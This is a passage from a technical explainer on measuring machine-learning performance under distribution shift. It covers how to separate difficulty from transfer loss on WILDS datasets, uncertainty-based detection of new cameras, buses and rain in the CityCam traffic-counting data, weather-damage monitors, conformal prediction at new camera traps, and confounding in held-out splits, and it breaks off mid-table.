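Both lists are scaled so that S is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The average S rose at every level for only a handful of the 19 kinds. With Gaussian noise, which adds random grain to an image, S mostly fell as the noise got stronger. The monitor still separated noisy images from clean ones almost perfectly, even at the lowest level. A test that only compared clean and noisy images would therefore not have revealed that S was not a reliable measure of how strong the noise was.

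Artificial spatter, which imitates splashes on the lens, gave the opposite result. S rose at every level, but the monitor barely detected the mildest spatter, with an AUROC of 55.0%, compared with 99.9% at the highest level. Real drops on camera 164 may behave similarly as they build up over the afternoon. An operator would then want to know how many drops it takes before the alarm becomes reliable, and whether the counts are already wrong by then. To find out, the designer could divide the images after 4 pm into half-hour steps and compare the counter's error with its uncertainty in each.

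## How much of the drop is caused by the shift?

If a vehicle counter does worse on rainy images than on dry ones, it may have failed to cope with a condition it never trained on. Or the rainy images may simply be harder, so that even a counter trained on rain would do badly on them. The ID-OOD gap combines the two effects. Let S(A, B) be the score of a model trained on conditions A and tested on conditions B, with A the training conditions and B the held-out ones. Then

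S(A, A) − S(A, B) = [S(A, A) − S(B, B)] + [S(B, B) − S(A, B)]

gap = difficulty + transfer loss

Suppose a detector trained on clear images finds 80% of the vehicles in clear weather and 50% in fog, while one trained on fog images finds 60% in fog. Of the first detector's 30-point drop, 20 points come from the difficulty of fog and 10 from transfer loss. You can't work out this split from the first detector's scores alone.

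### Keeping the test images fixed

Koh and colleagues recommend keeping the test images the same and changing the training images. This isn't always practical, so they describe five ways to get the in-distribution score and choose one for each of the ten WILDS datasets.

| ID comparison | Training data | Test data | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Held-out conditions | Held-out conditions | 0 |
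| Mixed-to-test | Both conditions | Held-out conditions | 4 |
| Train-to-train | Training conditions | Training conditions | 3 |
| Average | All groups | All groups, averaged | 2 |
| Random split | Random part of all data | Rest of the data | 1 |

Test-to-test measures S(B, B) directly. For a fair comparison, it needs a training set from the held-out conditions as large as the original one. No WILDS dataset has enough held-out data for this, since most of the data is in the training set.

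Mixed-to-test needs less data from B. The designer moves some held-out images into training, usually replacing others so that the training set stays the same size, and tests on the remaining held-out images. The result shows whether one model can handle both conditions, but it may understate S(B, B) because the model has to fit both at once and trains on only a few images from B.

Train-to-train is the ordinary ID test, with new images from the training groups. It needs no labelled training images from the held-out conditions and reuses the same model, but it doesn't control for differences in difficulty between the two test sets, so it can overstate or understate the loss caused by the shift. On RxRx1, where a model identifies genetic treatments from microscope images of cells, accuracy was 35.9% on the training batches and 29.9% on new batches, a gap of 6.0 points. Mixed-to-test gave 39.8%,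 a gap of 9.9 points. The new batches were easier because they contained slightly more of the cell type that the model recognizes best, and this hid part of the transfer loss in the train-to-train comparison.

The average comparison is used for subpopulation shifts, where every group is in the training data. It treats the average score as ID performance and the worst group's score as OOD performance. This needs no extra training data, but the worst group may be inherently harder. Chance can also lower the worst group's score when groups are small. If a model were 72% accurate for every product reviewer and each had written 50 reviews, the reviewer at the 10th percentile would still have a measured accuracy about 8 points below average.

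A random split pools the data from both conditions, shuffles it and keeps the training set at its original size. It is simple, but its test set mixes both conditions, so the test images change as well as the training images. In video, near-identical frames would also end up in both the training and test sets and inflate the ID score. Koh and colleagues use a random split only for a dataset of molecules, where they expect it to make the ID score too low, because many molecules in the random test set have no close relative in the training set.

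### One slide from the test hospital

Camelyon17, the tumour dataset in WILDS, has ten tissue slides from each of five hospitals, cut into small square patches. Accuracy drops from 93.2% at the training hospitals to 70.3% at the test hospital. This is a train-to-train comparison, so the 22.9-point drop includes any difference in difficulty between the training hospitals' patches and the test hospital's.

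The 93.2% is also probably too high as an estimate for new slides. The ID patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches overlap. Each patch is 96 pixels wide and starts 32 pixels after the previous one, so neighbours share two thirds of their area.

For a mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into training and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine slides rose by 11.9 points, from 71.0% to 82.9%. Results varied widely between training runs, but with ten runs in each setting, the gain is about three times its standard error. The test patches were identical in both settings, so their difficulty can't explain the gain. At least 11.9 points of the drop therefore came from having no images from that hospital in training.

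The other 10.3 points, between 82.9% and 93.2%, are not necessarily due to difficulty. The added slide had roughly 5,000 patches, about 6% of the test hospital's total and less than 2% of the enlarged training set, and it shows only one piece of tissue. More slides would probably have raised the score further, and Koh and colleagues consider 82.9% a likely underestimate.

A later result confirms that the test hospital's patches are not especially hard to classify. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (Zheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.3% accuracy on them with a classifier trained only on the three official training hospitals, so at most 2.7% of the patches are impossible for any model to classify correctly. The classifier compares patches using features from Phikon, a network pretrained on about 40 million tissue images. Its accuracy therefore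 doesn't show how well the original network, which Koh and colleagues trained from scratch, would do if it were trained on plenty of slides from the test hospital.

Pretraining alone doesn't explain the 97.3%, since a small neural network using the same Phikon features reached only 81.1%. Another classifier tested by Zheng and colleagues scored a random tumour patch higher than a random normal patch 99.4% of the time, but its accuracy was 84.8%. It missed 30% of the tumour patches because their scores fell below the fixed threshold of 0.5. That threshold was badly placed for the new hospital, and a few labelled patches from there might be enough to correct it.

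Another way to look for a hospital whose images are harder to classify is to use every hospital for both training and testing. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, trained simple classifiers on features from eight pretrained networks, using one Camelyon17 hospital at a time, and tested each classifier on the other four. Over the 20 pairs, the networks' average AUROC for telling tumour from normal tissue ranged from 88.5% to 99.6%. The averages for the five test hospitals had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so none stood out as much harder. If one had, it would take a score from a model trained at that same hospital to tell whether its images were hard or just unlike the others. Koyun has such scores but treats them as upper bounds, because training and test patches come from the same slides.

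Adding held-out images to training doesn't always help. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes a new CIFAR-10 test set, collected in the same way as the original. Adding 1,010 of the new images to training, about 2% of the training set, raised accuracy on the rest from 84.9% to 85.06% in one trial and 85.36% in another. With about 1,000 test images, differences this small could be chance. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports drops of 3–15% on new CIFAR-10 images and 11–14% on new ImageNet images, and attributes them to slightly harder images. The way people select images can produce such a difference in difficulty. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) links the ImageNet drop to differences in selection frequency, or how often annotators judge that an image fits its label.

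New images made up a similar share of the training data in the CIFAR-10 and Camelyon17 experiments, but only the Camelyon17 model improved clearly. A large improvement is good evidence of transfer loss, while a small one is weaker evidence of difficulty because the model may just need more examples.

### Wheat fields in Europe and overseas

GlobalWheat contains photographs of wheat fields, and a model must find each wheat head in them. The training images come from Europe and the test images from North America and Australia. An image's accuracy is the number of correctly found heads divided by the sum of correct, missed and falsely reported heads. The score is computed by averaging accuracy within each recording session and then across sessions.

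In the train-to-train comparison, accuracy was 77.1% on European fields and 51.2% overseas, a gap of 25.9 points. For the mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues replaced an equal number of training images with half of each overseas session, then tested on the other half. Accuracy on that half was 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for the model trained only on Europe. This gap is 13.7 points, about half the train-to-train gap.

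Roughly half of the original gap seems to be due to difficulty. But the mixed model had fewer overseas images than a full training set would contain, which makes the transfer loss look too small. The random halves of each session may also contain similar photographs of the same field, which would make the loss look too large. The Camelyon17 comparison avoids the second problem by moving a whole slide.

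Scores for individual sessions show how differently the two effects can combine:

| Session | Mixed training | Europe only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 78.3 | 77.1 | 1.2 |
| Ciudad Obregón, Mexico (23 March) | 65.6 | 63.3 | 2.3 |
| Manhattan, Kansas (25 May, filling stage) | 73.3 | 48.9 | 24.4 |
| Maricopa, Arizona (20 March) | 34.7 | 16.0 | 18.7 |

The European model works as well in Saskatoon as in Europe. It does badly in Kansas, but the mixed model scores nearly as high there as the European model does in Europe, so almost all of the drop is transfer loss. Most of the drop in the Mexican session comes from harder images. The Arizona photographs are hard for both models because they have strong contrast and leaves hide some of the heads. The European model also transfers badly to them. Each session's scores come from 30 to 100 images, so small differences mean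 little.

### New cameras

For randomly drawn cameras, train-to-train is often good enough, because neither side should be harder on average. Koh and colleagues expect iWildCam's 16-point gap to hold up in a test-to-test comparison, though they haven't run one. A single draw can still be unbalanced. If the difficulty of individual cameras has standard deviation s, the difference in average difficulty between n training cameras and m held-out cameras has standard deviation

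s · √(1/n + 1/m)

This is 0.16s for iWildCam's 243 training and 48 test traps, and 0.63s for CityCam's five and five, if every camera counts equally.

CityCam's repeated draws allow a better comparison without extra runs, because a camera that is in training in one run and held out in another can serve as its own control. The designer sets aside the same test frames from that camera in every run and compares the errors on them. If the camera shows a busy junction that is hard in both runs, that difficulty cancels out. Each run trains on five cameras, so this is a mixed-to-test comparison with a nearly constant amount of training data.

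### Blocked views and blurred images

A bus that hides half the road, or a lens covered in water drops, makes counting harder even for people. Random selection can't balance this, because every held-out image has the same problem. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the performance drop is caused by the shift without a second counting model trained on such images.

CityCam's roughly 1,000 bus frames are barely enough for that. Test-to-test would need about 17,000 bus frames to match the size of the ordinary training set. For mixed-to-test, the designer could divide the bus crossings into five parts, train on four parts plus ordinary frames, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. Each counter would train on about 800 bus frames, and all 1,000 would contribute to the result. Each crossing has to stay within one part, so if the 1,000 frames show only 20 long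 crossings, each test part has four.

The designer could also train counters with 100, 200, 400 and 800 bus frames. If the error is still falling at 800, more frames would probably lower it further, which would mean the measured transfer loss is too small. If the error levels off early, what remains is more likely due to hidden cars, unreliable labels or the limits of the network.

For the rainy afternoon of 23 February, the designer could use the weather tags to look for other rainy days and add them to the training data, while still holding out that afternoon. Both counters would then be tested on the same blurred images and uncertain labels. Random labelling errors would affect both, but a consistent labelling habit, such as leaving out vehicles behind a raindrop, would favour the counter that had learned it from other rainy days.

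When there are enough labelled held-out images to test a model but too few to retrain one, the designer can divide the drop in another way. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, first train a classifier to tell training inputs from held-out ones. Inputs that it can't confidently place form a shared set S, which represents what the two sides have in common. If π(x) is the classifier's probability that input x is held out, with both sides equally represented, then training examples get a weight proportional to π(x) and held-out examples one proportional to 1 − π(x). The increase in loss is the sum of three parts:

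| Part | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar inputs | Training loss on S − training loss | Held-out data have more of the hard cases already in training |
| Changed answers | Held-out loss on S − training loss on S | Similar inputs now have different correct answers |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Held-out loss − held-out loss on S | The model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training |

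This works poorly for the bus split. A classifier would recognize nearly every bus frame, leaving hardly any shared images, so most of the drop would count as "unfamiliar inputs". That category doesn't separate images that are hard because they are new from images that are hard for everyone. Cai and colleagues also allow the comparison to use a single property instead of the whole image. Using the number of vehicles, the method could estimate how much of the drop comes from busier traffic in the bus frames.

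### Quality and stability

Navarro and colleagues summarize their driving splits with two scores, both based on a ratio of errors:

ratio = error of the reference / error of the model

For *quality*, the reference is a naive model on the same split, which sees only the car's own past path. For *stability*, it is the same kind of model trained and tested on the uniform split. A ratio above 1 means the model's error is lower than the reference's. The score for one split is

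score = average over five error measures of √(ratio on seen scenes × ratio on unseen scenes)

and the overall score averages the three shifted splits.

Quality compares two models on the same scenes, which helps control for difficulty. But it combines seen and unseen scenes into one score, so it can hide the drop between them. A model with ratios of 4 on seen scenes and 1 on unseen scenes scores √(4 × 1) = 2, the same as a model with ratios of 2 on both.

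Stability is measured by changing the test scenes as well as the training scenes, so it partly reflects how difficult the test scenes are. The naive model's stability on Environments is 1.19, apparently because the straight roads in that split are easy for it. Its average over the three splits is 1.03, higher than that of any of the four full models, even though its error (MinFDE6) is by far the highest. Navarro and colleagues point out that a weak model may degrade little because its performance is already poor, so they also report quality. Koyun found a similar problem with an index that includes the ratio of OOD to ID performance. CLIP had the lowest ID AUROC on five of six tissue datasets, but ranked second of eight in the index when labels were scarce.

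Averaging different error measures can also hide a failure. On BackgroundAgents, MTR, the largest of the models, has a near-perfect average stability of 0.991, even though its MinFDE6 rises by 21% from seen to unseen scenes. Its collision rate falls by 39%, which gives that measure a stability of 1.23 and offsets the other four, whose average is 0.93.

### Is the induced shift the only difference?

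Navarro and colleagues attribute all the differences they report to the induced shift. But on BackgroundAgents, MinFDE6 rises by 12.3% for the naive model, compared with 21% to 27% for the four full models. Masking the irrelevant road users can't explain the naive model's increase, so the held-out scenes must differ in some other way, such as how the car moves.

The naive model's 12.3% increase in error shows that something besides transfer changed, but it can't measure how much that contributed. If that increase is treated as difficulty, dividing the full models' increases by it leaves a transfer loss of 8% to 13%. Subtracting in metres leaves none, because the naive model's error rises by 1.39 metres and the full models' errors rise by 0.52 to 1.03. The naive model also trained only on the seen scenes, so its own increase may include some transfer loss.

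Models trained on the uniform split could give a better answer without any retraining. Their training data include many scenes with large numbers of irrelevant road users, and about 1,000 of the scenes held out in BackgroundAgents are also in the uniform test set. Neither the uniform version of a model nor the BackgroundAgents version has trained on those 1,000 scenes, and their training sets are the same size. Scoring both versions on these scenes, with the irrelevant road users removed for both, would show how much of the error comes from leaving such scenes out of training.

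## Can a model tell that data come from a held-out group?

A vehicle counter that miscounts at a new junction or when a bus blocks its view is still useful if its uncertainty rises at the same time, because an operator can then set those counts aside. Two papers by the same team test this on all three CityCam splits. *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification* reports how well the model's uncertainty matches its errors. The later paper, on weight entropy (de Mathelin et al., first posted in 2023 and published in revised form in 2025), reports AUROC and FPR@95.

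In both papers, the small networks that count vehicles from ResNet50's output have three hidden layers of 100 neurons, and each gives a count μ and a standard deviation σ. An ordinary deep ensemble consists of five such networks with different random starting weights. For detection, the uncertainty score of an image is

u = average of the five σ² + variance of the five μ

Suppose all five networks predict a standard deviation of 2. If their predicted counts are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, then u = 4 + 2 = 6. If their predicted counts are 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18, then u = 4 + 32 = 36. A good detector needs this wider spread on unfamiliar images. Ordinary training does little to produce it, because all five networks fit the same images and standard practice keeps their weights small, so they often predict similar counts on unfamiliar images too.

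### How DARE and MaxWEnt create disagreement

DARE makes the weights as large as the training data allow. Each network trains normally until its loss falls below a threshold, set at 1.25 times the ordinary ensemble's validation loss. An extra loss term then rewards large weights, but it switches off whenever the loss rises back above the threshold. Weights can grow without harm if they are attached to neurons that the training images barely activate. Suppose such a neuron has a value of 0.01 on training images. If one network multiplies it by 100 and another by −100, their vehicle counts differ by only 2 on those images, but by 100 on an image that raises the neuron to 0.5.

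MaxWEnt (maximum weight entropy) starts from a trained network and replaces each weight with a range of values around it. Training then widens these ranges to increase entropy, a measure of how spread out the weights are, as far as possible without making the counts on training images much worse. To score an image, de Mathelin and colleagues draw 50 sets of weights from the ranges, or 250 for an ensemble of five, and measure how much the resulting counts vary.

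For a linear model, they work out the ideal width exactly. Let a² be the average square of a feature on the training data, and φ the width of the range for its weight. Random variation in the weight adds a²φ² to the average squared error, while the reward for entropy is λ log φ², where λ sets its strength. The best trade-off is

φ² = λ / a²

so the range is wide where the training data have small values, as in DARE.

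This misses images whose features are each ordinary in size but unusual in combination. The stronger version, MaxWEnt-SVD, uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the features vary together, and sets a width for each direction instead of each feature. Suppose two features each have an average square of 1 and nearly always rise and fall together, with an average product of 0.99. The table compares the prediction's variance for a usual and an unusual combination.

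| Feature values | MaxWEnt | MaxWEnt-SVD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (usual) | 2λ | 1λ |
| 1 and −1 (unusual) | 2λ | 200λ |

Both versions add the same average error on the training data, but only MaxWEnt-SVD distinguishes the two inputs.

### The largest errors went undetected

The NLL scores below are averages over five runs. Lower is better.

| Split | Ensemble, ID | Ensemble, OOD | DARE, ID | DARE, OOD |
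|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cameras | 1.03 | 6.04 | 1.18 | 3.64 |
| Buses | 0.89 | 3.66 | 1.06 | 2.99 |
| Rainy afternoon | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1.27 | 2.33 |

The detection scores are averages over three runs, with AUROC in percent.

| Split | Ensemble | MaxWEnt, five networks | MaxWEnt-SVD, one network | MaxWEnt-SVD, five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cameras | 52.1 | 58.5 | 92.3 | 96.9 |
| Buses | 77.9 | 80.5 | 87.0 | 88.6 |
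| Rainy afternoon | 77.5 | 80.8 | 85.7 | 86.7 |

New cameras raise the ordinary ensemble's NLL by far the most, and they are also the shift it can't detect. An AUROC of 52.1% means that its uncertainty was about as high on the training cameras as on the held-out ones, so an operator relying on it would have had no warning. If the ensemble's standard deviations matched its errors on the training cameras and stayed the same on the new ones, an NLL increase of 5.01 would mean that the typical error on new cameras was about 3.3 times the predicted standard deviation. This is only a rough guide, because the NLL and AUROC come from separately trained ensembles.

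Differences in the amount of traffic could explain all three of the ensemble's AUROC scores. The score u includes each network's σ, which probably grows with the number of vehicles because vehicles are harder to count on busy streets. Random draws of cameras are equally busy on average, which would give an AUROC near 50%. Images with a big bus and images from late in the day may show more traffic. Comparing ID and OOD images with the same number of vehicles would test this explanation.

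DARE cuts the ensemble's NLL gap on new cameras from 5.01 to 2.46 but slightly worsens the ID score. The smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean DARE counts better on new cameras, because larger standard deviations on the same wrong counts would also lower the NLL. Its calibration error there is still 0.23, compared with 0.28 for the ordinary ensemble. The MaxWEnt comparison doesn't include DARE, so it is unclear whether DARE or MaxWEnt detects new cameras better.

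Most of MaxWEnt-SVD's advantage comes from using directions in feature space instead of single features. On new cameras, one network with SVD scores 34 points higher than five without it, so new cameras may differ from old ones mainly in how ResNet50's features combine. MaxWEnt-SVD with five networks has an FPR@95 of 15.3% on this split. Every method without SVD has an FPR@95 of at least 93%, close to the 95% expected from guessing.

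In *Weight Entropy-Maximised Evidential Metamodel for Uncertainty Quantification (Student Abstract)*, Bala, Chauhan and Sethi (2026) combine MaxWEnt with another uncertainty method and report higher AUROC on medical images and ordinary photographs. Their benchmarks don't hold out cameras or weather, so they don't show whether the CityCam result holds for other street cameras.

### How many alarms would an operator get?

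The FPR@95 on the bus images is high, at 53.5%, even though the AUROC is 88.6%. De Mathelin and colleagues don't state whether the bus images or the ordinary images are the positives for the FPR@95. The table shows both readings for 1,000 bus images and 17,000 new ordinary images, the same proportions as in the split.

| Positives | Detector | Bus images flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
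|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus images | Ensemble | 950 | 13,940 | 6% |
| Bus images | MaxWEnt-SVD | 950 | 9,095 | 9% |
| Ordinary images | Ensemble | 180 | 850 | 17% |
| Ordinary images | MaxWEnt-SVD | 465 | 850 | 35% |

When the threshold is set with bus images as the positives, MaxWEnt-SVD catches nearly all of them but also flags more than half of the ordinary traffic images. The standard ensemble's flags are then right barely more often than the 5.6% expected from flagging images at random. With ordinary images as the positives, MaxWEnt-SVD raises few false alarms but misses 535 bus images. Neither threshold would suit an operator who has to check every alarm by hand.

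The two readings are different points on the same curve, and a city could choose another threshold. It could also raise an alarm only after several uncertain images in a row. This would remove isolated false alarms without missing many buses, because a bus in slow traffic blocks the view for a while. False alarms with a lasting cause, such as a traffic jam, would remain.

### Too high a score for the rainy afternoon

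Weather-Shift's OOD set starts at 2 pm, but the rain came only around 4 pm. If a share r of the OOD images differs from the training data and the rest match it, even a perfect detector can only guess on the matching images. Its AUROC is then

AUROC = r · 100% + (1 − r) · 50%

With r = 1/2, the limit is 75%. All 13 methods in the MaxWEnt comparison score higher, from 76.7% for a single Bayesian neural network to 86.7% for MaxWEnt-SVD. Chance could explain why the lowest scores are slightly above 75%, but it does not explain a score of 86.7%.

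AUROC is an average over the OOD images, so it can be split by time of day. If half of the images were taken before 4 pm, MaxWEnt-SVD must have an AUROC of at least 73.4% on them, even if it detects every later image perfectly. Either the detectors respond to something in the afternoon images before the rain, or well over half of the images were taken after 4 pm. The second explanation could account for the score on its own only if at least 73% of the OOD images were taken after 4 pm. Scoring the images from 2 pm to 4 pm separately would show whether the detectors respond to anything before the rain.

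De Mathelin and colleagues' plot of the predictions over the afternoon favours the first explanation. It compares the ordinary ensemble with a single MaxWEnt network without SVD. Between 2 pm and 2:30 pm, both give narrow intervals that cover the true counts well. MaxWEnt's intervals widen only after 5 pm, as drops build up on the lens. If only images from the last hour stood out, and the images were evenly spread between 2 pm and 6 pm, the AUROC could be at most 62.5%, but this MaxWEnt network's is 77.3%. The plot shows only one example camera, and the others may behave differently.

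The ordinary ensemble's intervals don't widen in the rain. At around 5:30 pm, when the blur is severe enough to impair counting, they look narrower than before 2:30 pm, possibly because blur hides the vehicles. The image then produces features like those of a nearly empty road, for which a small standard deviation is normally right. The ensemble's AUROC of 77.5% on this split is therefore poor evidence that it detects rain.

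### Were the ID test images too easy?

Detection scores also depend on the ID images. For tabular measurement data, de Mathelin and colleagues randomly set aside 10% of the ID data for testing and 5% of the rest for validation. They say that CityCam uses the same setting, which probably includes this random selection, although they name only the networks, the training procedure and the competing methods.

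With these proportions, 85.5% of the ID images go into training. By the earlier calculation for neighbouring frames, the chance that a test image has at least one adjacent image in training is 1 − 0.145² ≈ 98%. Such leakage would make the AUROC too high and the FPR@95 and ID NLL too low. The random validation images have the same problem, so when the researchers keep the version of the network with the best validation score, they could favour one that has partly memorized its training images.

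It is unclear how much this leakage changes the scores. The ordinary ensemble reached only 52.1% on new cameras, so leakage on its own doesn't make unfamiliar images easy to detect. MaxWEnt-SVD may be more affected because it reacts to small departures from the training data. In the weather split, random selection could also help explain why the dry afternoon stands out, because the morning test images have near-copies in training and the afternoon images have none. Holding out whole hours of video from the training cameras and retraining would give a fairer ID test.

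### Should a new camera raise an alarm?

MaxWEnt-SVD gets its best detection score on new cameras, where de Mathelin and colleagues expect users to want a usable count instead of an alarm. An alarm is still better than no warning there, because the ordinary ensemble's stated uncertainty fits its errors so badly on new cameras. However, a city already knows when it has installed a new camera. It needs to know which of that camera's images have wrong counts.

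AUROC for separating old cameras from new ones can favour a monitor that raises unnecessary alarms. Suppose a counter is right on half of the images from a new camera. A monitor that flags only the images the counter gets wrong, and treats the rest like familiar images, has an AUROC of 75%. A monitor that flags every image from the new camera has an AUROC of 100%, even though half of its alarms are unnecessary.

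A more useful test splits the new camera's images into two halves by uncertainty and compares the average counting error in each. If the error is 2 vehicles in the low-uncertainty half and 8 in the high-uncertainty half, the uncertainty helps the operator choose which counts to keep. If the error is 5 in both halves, the monitor has detected the new camera but can't identify the bad counts.

MaxWEnt's uncertainty also has a drawback as an error bar. On the tables of measurements, its intervals for ID data were on average more than 50 times as wide as the ordinary ensemble's. De Mathelin and colleagues therefore recommend two passes. The first uses the full ranges of weights to decide whether to raise an alarm. If there is no alarm, the second gives the count and its interval using weights kept closer to their trained values, which they call clipping. In the extrapolation test, where the networks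 train on the middle half of each table, clipping lowered the average ID NLL of MaxWEnt-SVD with five networks from −0.04 to −0.71, about the same as the ordinary ensemble's −0.69.

This works well for a bus, where the city can discard the count. It is less helpful for a new camera whose counts the city wants to keep, because clipping also removes much of the extra uncertainty on unfamiliar data. The clipped intervals might be too narrow, like the ordinary ensemble's. For this purpose, DARE's lower NLL on new cameras is more relevant than MaxWEnt-SVD's high AUROC.

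### Detecting real snow, fog and rain

A monitor could instead ignore new scenes and react only to poor image quality. Becker and colleagues argue that general OOD detectors often flag clean images of unfamiliar scenes and miss damaged images of familiar ones. They train their monitor to produce similar representations of two different photographs that have the same artificial damage. Because the photographs differ in content, the network has to rely on the damage.

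On ordinary photographs with mixed artificial damage, the monitor's AUROC rises from 88.6% at the mildest level to 97.1% at the strongest. The best score based on an object detector's own confidence has an AUROC of 52.9% at the mildest level and 77.7% at the strongest. Becker and colleagues note that a detector may find no objects in a badly damaged image and assign high confidence to that result. The ordinary ensemble's narrow intervals on the rainy afternoon may have a similar cause.

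Real weather is harder to detect. These are the monitor's AUROC scores in percent on the driving recordings, with and without artificial snow, fog and rain in its training data:

| Archive | Weather held out | Without artificial weather | With artificial weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog | Heavy snow | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| Seeing Through Fog | Dense fog | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| Seeing Through Fog | Heavy rain | 78.8 | 86.7 |
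| BDD100K | Heavy rain | 65.0 | 88.5 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Heavy snow | 85.3 | 95.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Heavy rain | 64.2 | 81.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Dense fog | 91.0 | 97.3 |

Among the real weather conditions, only dense fog in DSERT-RoLL scores higher than the mildest artificial damage did. No type of weather is consistently the easiest to detect. Heavy rain has the highest score in Seeing Through Fog and the lowest in DSERT-RoLL, so a single result for rain is weak evidence of how a monitor would perform on another archive. Real rain also varies more than artificial rain, and wipers can clear a car's windscreen, while nobody wipes a street camera.

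After training on ordinary photographs, the monitor can still separate clean from artificially damaged images in DETRAC, a collection of traffic-camera video, with an AUROC of 94.7% at the mildest level of damage. Both the clean and damaged images come from DETRAC, so this result doesn't show that a threshold chosen on the old photographs would accept clean images from the new cameras. Becker and colleagues set the threshold on clean images from the place where the monitor will run, and warn that a change of camera may require setting it again. A city could set the threshold with a week of dry-weather images from each new junction, without any vehicle counts.

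### Wider answers at new camera traps

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compares many methods for estimating uncertainty on the wildlife images of iWildCam2020-WILDS. At new cameras, ensembles were both more accurate and better calibrated than single networks. The paper measures calibration with a signed error, which is accuracy minus confidence, averaged over the images. A classifier that is 70% accurate but 85% confident has an error of −0.15, and the minus sign indicates overconfidence.

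This doesn't contradict the ensemble's failure on CityCam. Seligmann and colleagues compare ensembles with single networks on the same new traps, but they don't compare uncertainty between old and new traps. An ensemble can be less overconfident than a single network and still be unable to tell the cameras apart. The wildlife classifiers also learn from 243 traps, compared with five cameras in CityCam, so a new trap may be more similar to the training data.

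A classifier can give a longer list of possible species when it is unsure, instead of raising an alarm. Conformal prediction sets the length of the list so that the list should contain the right species a fixed share of the time, such as 90%. It scores each of a set of labelled images that the classifier didn't train on as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave the correct species. It then finds the threshold that 90% of these scores stay below. If the threshold is 0.98, the list for a new image includes every species with a probability of at least 2%. A vehicle counter can give an interval instead of a list, such as 8 to 15 vehicles.

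The 90% guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, measure what happens under iWildCam's natural shift between camera traps. Here are the results for a target of 90%:

| Method | Lists with the right species (%) | Average number of species listed |
|---|---|---|
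| No correction | 79.6 | 24.4 |
| Correction, cautious version | 85.2 | 37.5 |
| Correction, stronger version | 88.2 | 46.2 |
| Ideal correction | 90.0 | 51.6 |

Without a correction, the right species is missing from about 20% of the lists, twice the promised rate. The correction uses 300 labelled images from before the shift and 300 unlabelled ones from after it. It reweights the labelled images so that their scores are distributed more like those after the shift.

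The images after the shift have no labels, so their true scores are unknown, and Correia and Louizos estimate a range for them. In the stronger version, they calculate one end of the range by assuming that the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, and the other by drawing the species at random from all the classes. The true scores usually fall within this range, but this isn't guaranteed. The cautious version uses the lowest and highest possible score for each image, which gives a wider range that always contains the true score.

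The stronger version nearly restores the promised 90%, but its lists contain 46 species on average, a quarter of the 182 classes. Such long lists are of little use to someone who wants to know which animal passed the camera. Even the ideal correction needs 52 species, so a better correction can't shorten the lists. They can become short again only if the classifier gets better at recognizing animals at new traps.

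Correcting for a shift when nothing has changed can make the lists less reliable, so Correia and Louizos recommend checking for a shift first, perhaps with unlabelled images. This check is much easier than judging each image separately because it can pool many images. With 300 independent images on each side and no shift, the measured AUROC varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. A detector with an AUROC of 60% would be nearly useless for a single image, but over 300 images it would give clear evidence of a change. The ordinary CityCam ensemble's AUROC of 52.1% would be too close to 50% to give such evidence. Images from one camera resemble one another, so a city would need more than 300 of them, spread over several days.

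## What else changes when a group is held out?

A weather split puts dry images on one side and rainy images on the other, but the two sides may also differ in time of day, light and traffic. If one of these affects the model's errors, readers may blame rain for a drop in performance that it didn't cause. This is confounding, where a second factor changes together with the one being tested. It can occur even when the rainy images are no harder in themselves. A counter may do badly on them only because it never trained on similar images, but those images could be unfamiliar because of rain, dusk or heavy traffic.

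### What comes with a new camera, a bus or rain

A new camera records different traffic as well as a different view. For *Scaling Traffic Insights with AI and Language Model-Powered Camera Systems*, Zuo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected images from 936 public traffic cameras in New York. About 60% of the cameras face city streets and intersections, 32% face highways, and 8% are at tunnels and bridges. If three of CityCam's ten cameras faced highways, a random split into two groups of five would put all three in the same group one time in six. The score for new cameras would then partly measure performance on a new type of road.

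With a real new camera, the lens, street and traffic all change at once, but the lens alone can affect a model. In *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, Tan (2026) turned each of 40 street panoramas into two pictures, simulating a narrow-angle and a wide-angle camera at the same place and moment. A model that compares images and answers in words still reported physical changes to the street in 23 of the 40 pairs. When Tan converted both pictures to a common camera, the number fell to 2.

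Images with a bus in front of the camera come mostly from streets with bus routes and hours with frequent service. All five cameras in CityCam's bus split have such images, but a camera beside a bus stop may supply most of them. Suppose one camera supplies 60% of the bus images and 20% of the ordinary ones. Its counts are off by 4 vehicles on average, and the other cameras' counts by 2, whether or not a bus is present. The average error is then 3.2 vehicles on bus images and 2.4 on ordinary images, even though a bus doesn't change any camera's average error.

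The rain in CityCam fell late in the afternoon, so the rainy recordings also have fading light and rush-hour traffic. Rain also changes traffic itself. *WED-Net* (2026) describes a model that predicts taxi traffic in New York and Washington. When its designers removed parts of the model one at a time, removing the weather data hurt its predictions most, especially in extreme weather.

Rain can therefore coincide with some changes and cause others. Rush hour would have happened without the rain, but extra taxis may be on the road because of it. A designer who wants to measure only the effect of blurred images should correct for both. A city that wants to know how well its counter works on rainy days should correct for rush hour but not for the traffic that rain causes.

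### A drop that rain did not cause

Suppose a counter's error depends only on whether it is rush hour. The numbers are invented.

| | Error, dry | Error, rain | Dry images (ID) | Rainy images (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
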